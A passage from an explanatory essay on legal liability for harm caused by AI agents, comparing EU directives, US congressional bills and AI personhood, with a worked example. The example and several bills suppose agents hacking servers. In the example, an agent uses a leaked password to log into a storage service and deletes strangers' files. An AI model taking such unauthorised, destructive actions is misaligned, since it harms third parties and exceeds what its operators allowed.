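A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as consumers. In some cases, once a victim had shown that a company breached a duty of care, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. That would have helped with the hardest step, proving causation, because a victim who can prove that a company skipped its safety tests may still be unable to prove that testing would have changed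 a particular output.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act made it unnecessary, but the product rules don't cover companies that merely use an AI system carelessly. Claims against those companies still depend on each country's fault-based liability law.

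### Proposals in the US Congress

The Trump administration also favours liability, in its case as an alternative to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts doubt that existing law makes them liable. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which the company behind an agent may not have had. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

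Dickinson Wright is more confident than Weil that negligence and product liability already cover such conduct. The two views are partly compatible, since a careless company can be liable now, while Weil's worry applies best to a company that took reasonable care and intended no harm.

The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would cover an agent that broke into a stranger's server, for example. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and had a discussion draft by 4 December, so they are still collecting comments on the text. The bill has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It also provides civil penalties, according to the Office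 of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but these normally go to the government rather than to the victim.

Other proposals differ mainly in how much the victim would have to prove about the company. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would require more proof. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking.

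The argument for liability without carelessness is easiest to see with figures. Take the company whose coding agent wrongly deletes customers' data about 50 times a year, and suppose that each loss costs $20,000:

Expected harm per year = 50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000

If the company has to pay for every loss, it gains by spending up to $500,000 a year on a precaution that halves deletions. Under a negligence rule, it has the same incentive only if a court would consider it careless to omit the precaution. A well-informed court might, but the victim would first have to learn that the precaution existed and then prove that a reasonable company would have used it.

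The developer often doesn't control how a customer uses its agent. If the developer pays for every loss, a business that gives an agent unlimited permissions may take too little care. Contracts can correct for this, and some go much further. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause settles whether the provider or its customer bears the loss, but it doesn't normally bind anyone who didn't sign it. An outsider could still sue the provider, which would then try to recover the money from the customer.

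### Could the AI system itself be liable?

Companies are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although nobody supposes that they have feelings. An AI system could therefore become a legal person without meeting any of the conditions for moral responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate people for the damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament opposed the idea.

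More recent arguments for personhood focus less on compensation. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that a system with something to lose would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them. If they are right, property would also make threats of punishment against AI systems more effective, because the systems would then have something to lose.

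Legal personhood for an AI agent would, by itself, do little for a victim. If the agent owed $400,000 in damages and had $10,000 in its account, the victim would recover 2.5%. If the new status also protected the developer, much as limited liability protects a company's shareholders, the victim would be worse off than under present law. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Compulsory insurance would cover the shortfall, but legislators can require developers to carry insurance, as they do drivers, without making the agent a person.

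Personhood might be useful if an agent's owner has vanished, leaving it running on rented servers with money in a digital wallet, because a victim would at least have a defendant with some assets. But even here the law has other options. In maritime law, a claimant can bring a case against a ship and have the court sell it to pay the debt, without the ship needing to have rights.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the natural environment, and Utah barred its government bodies in 2024 from granting it to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and hold people and companies responsible for the harm these systems cause. These measures currently have little effect on victims' ability to get compensation, because the defendants worth suing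 are the companies.

A middle course would give AI agents legal duties but not the rights of a person. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares this with a "fictive" approach, in which a court asks whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The essay argues for actual duties, mainly because agents may think and act so differently from people that the comparison fails. Under either approach, a court could find that the agent had done wrong and make the company pay, as an employer pays for an employee's wrongs, whether or not the agent owned anything.

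### One accident under each set of rules

Suppose a firm that prints photo books runs an AI agent on its computers. The agent needs storage space, finds a password that an engineer at an online storage service has left exposed, logs in and deletes other people's files to make room. Ana loses her family photographs, which a specialist restores for $2,000. Ben, a wedding photographer, has to refund his clients $30,000. The agent's developer had taken reasonable care and warned its customers to limit what the agent could access, but the printing firm ignored the warning.

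The table shows who would probably have to pay if the accident happened where each set of rules applied.

| Rules | Ana's $2,000 | Ben's $30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | The printing firm and perhaps the storage service, if she proves carelessness | The same, if the court accepts that deleted files are damaged property |
| Negligence with AB 316 | The same, and neither can answer that the agent acted on its own | The same |
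| EU product directive | The developer, if the agent was defective | Nobody under the directive, so he needs a claim under national law |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | The printing firm, possibly with easier proof that its fault caused the loss | The same |
| SAFE AI Act draft, as reported | The developer | The developer |
| Legal personhood alone | The agent, as far as its money goes | The same |

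In the first row, Ben would have difficulty recovering damages because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses in negligence cases. *Moffatt* would not help him or Ana, because no chatbot told them anything.

In California, the defendants could also dispute their shares of the fault. If a jury assigned 70% to the printing firm and 30% to the storage service, their shares of Ben's $30,000 loss would be $21,000 and $9,000. Because California makes wrongdoers jointly liable for financial losses, Ben could collect the full amount from either defendant and leave them to divide the cost between themselves. If the printing firm went bankrupt, he could still collect all of it from the storage service.

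In the EU, the developer would point to its warning as evidence that the agent was as safe as people could expect. Ana's lawyers would reply that people don't expect a photo-printing tool to break into a stranger's storage. If she won, the printing firm's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed her, though the developer could try to recover money from the firm.

The results differ most if the printing firm and the storage service had been careful as well. Ana and Ben would then get nothing under negligence law, with or without AB 316. The developer could still owe Ana her $2,000 under the EU directive, and would probably owe both of them under the draft SAFE AI Act.
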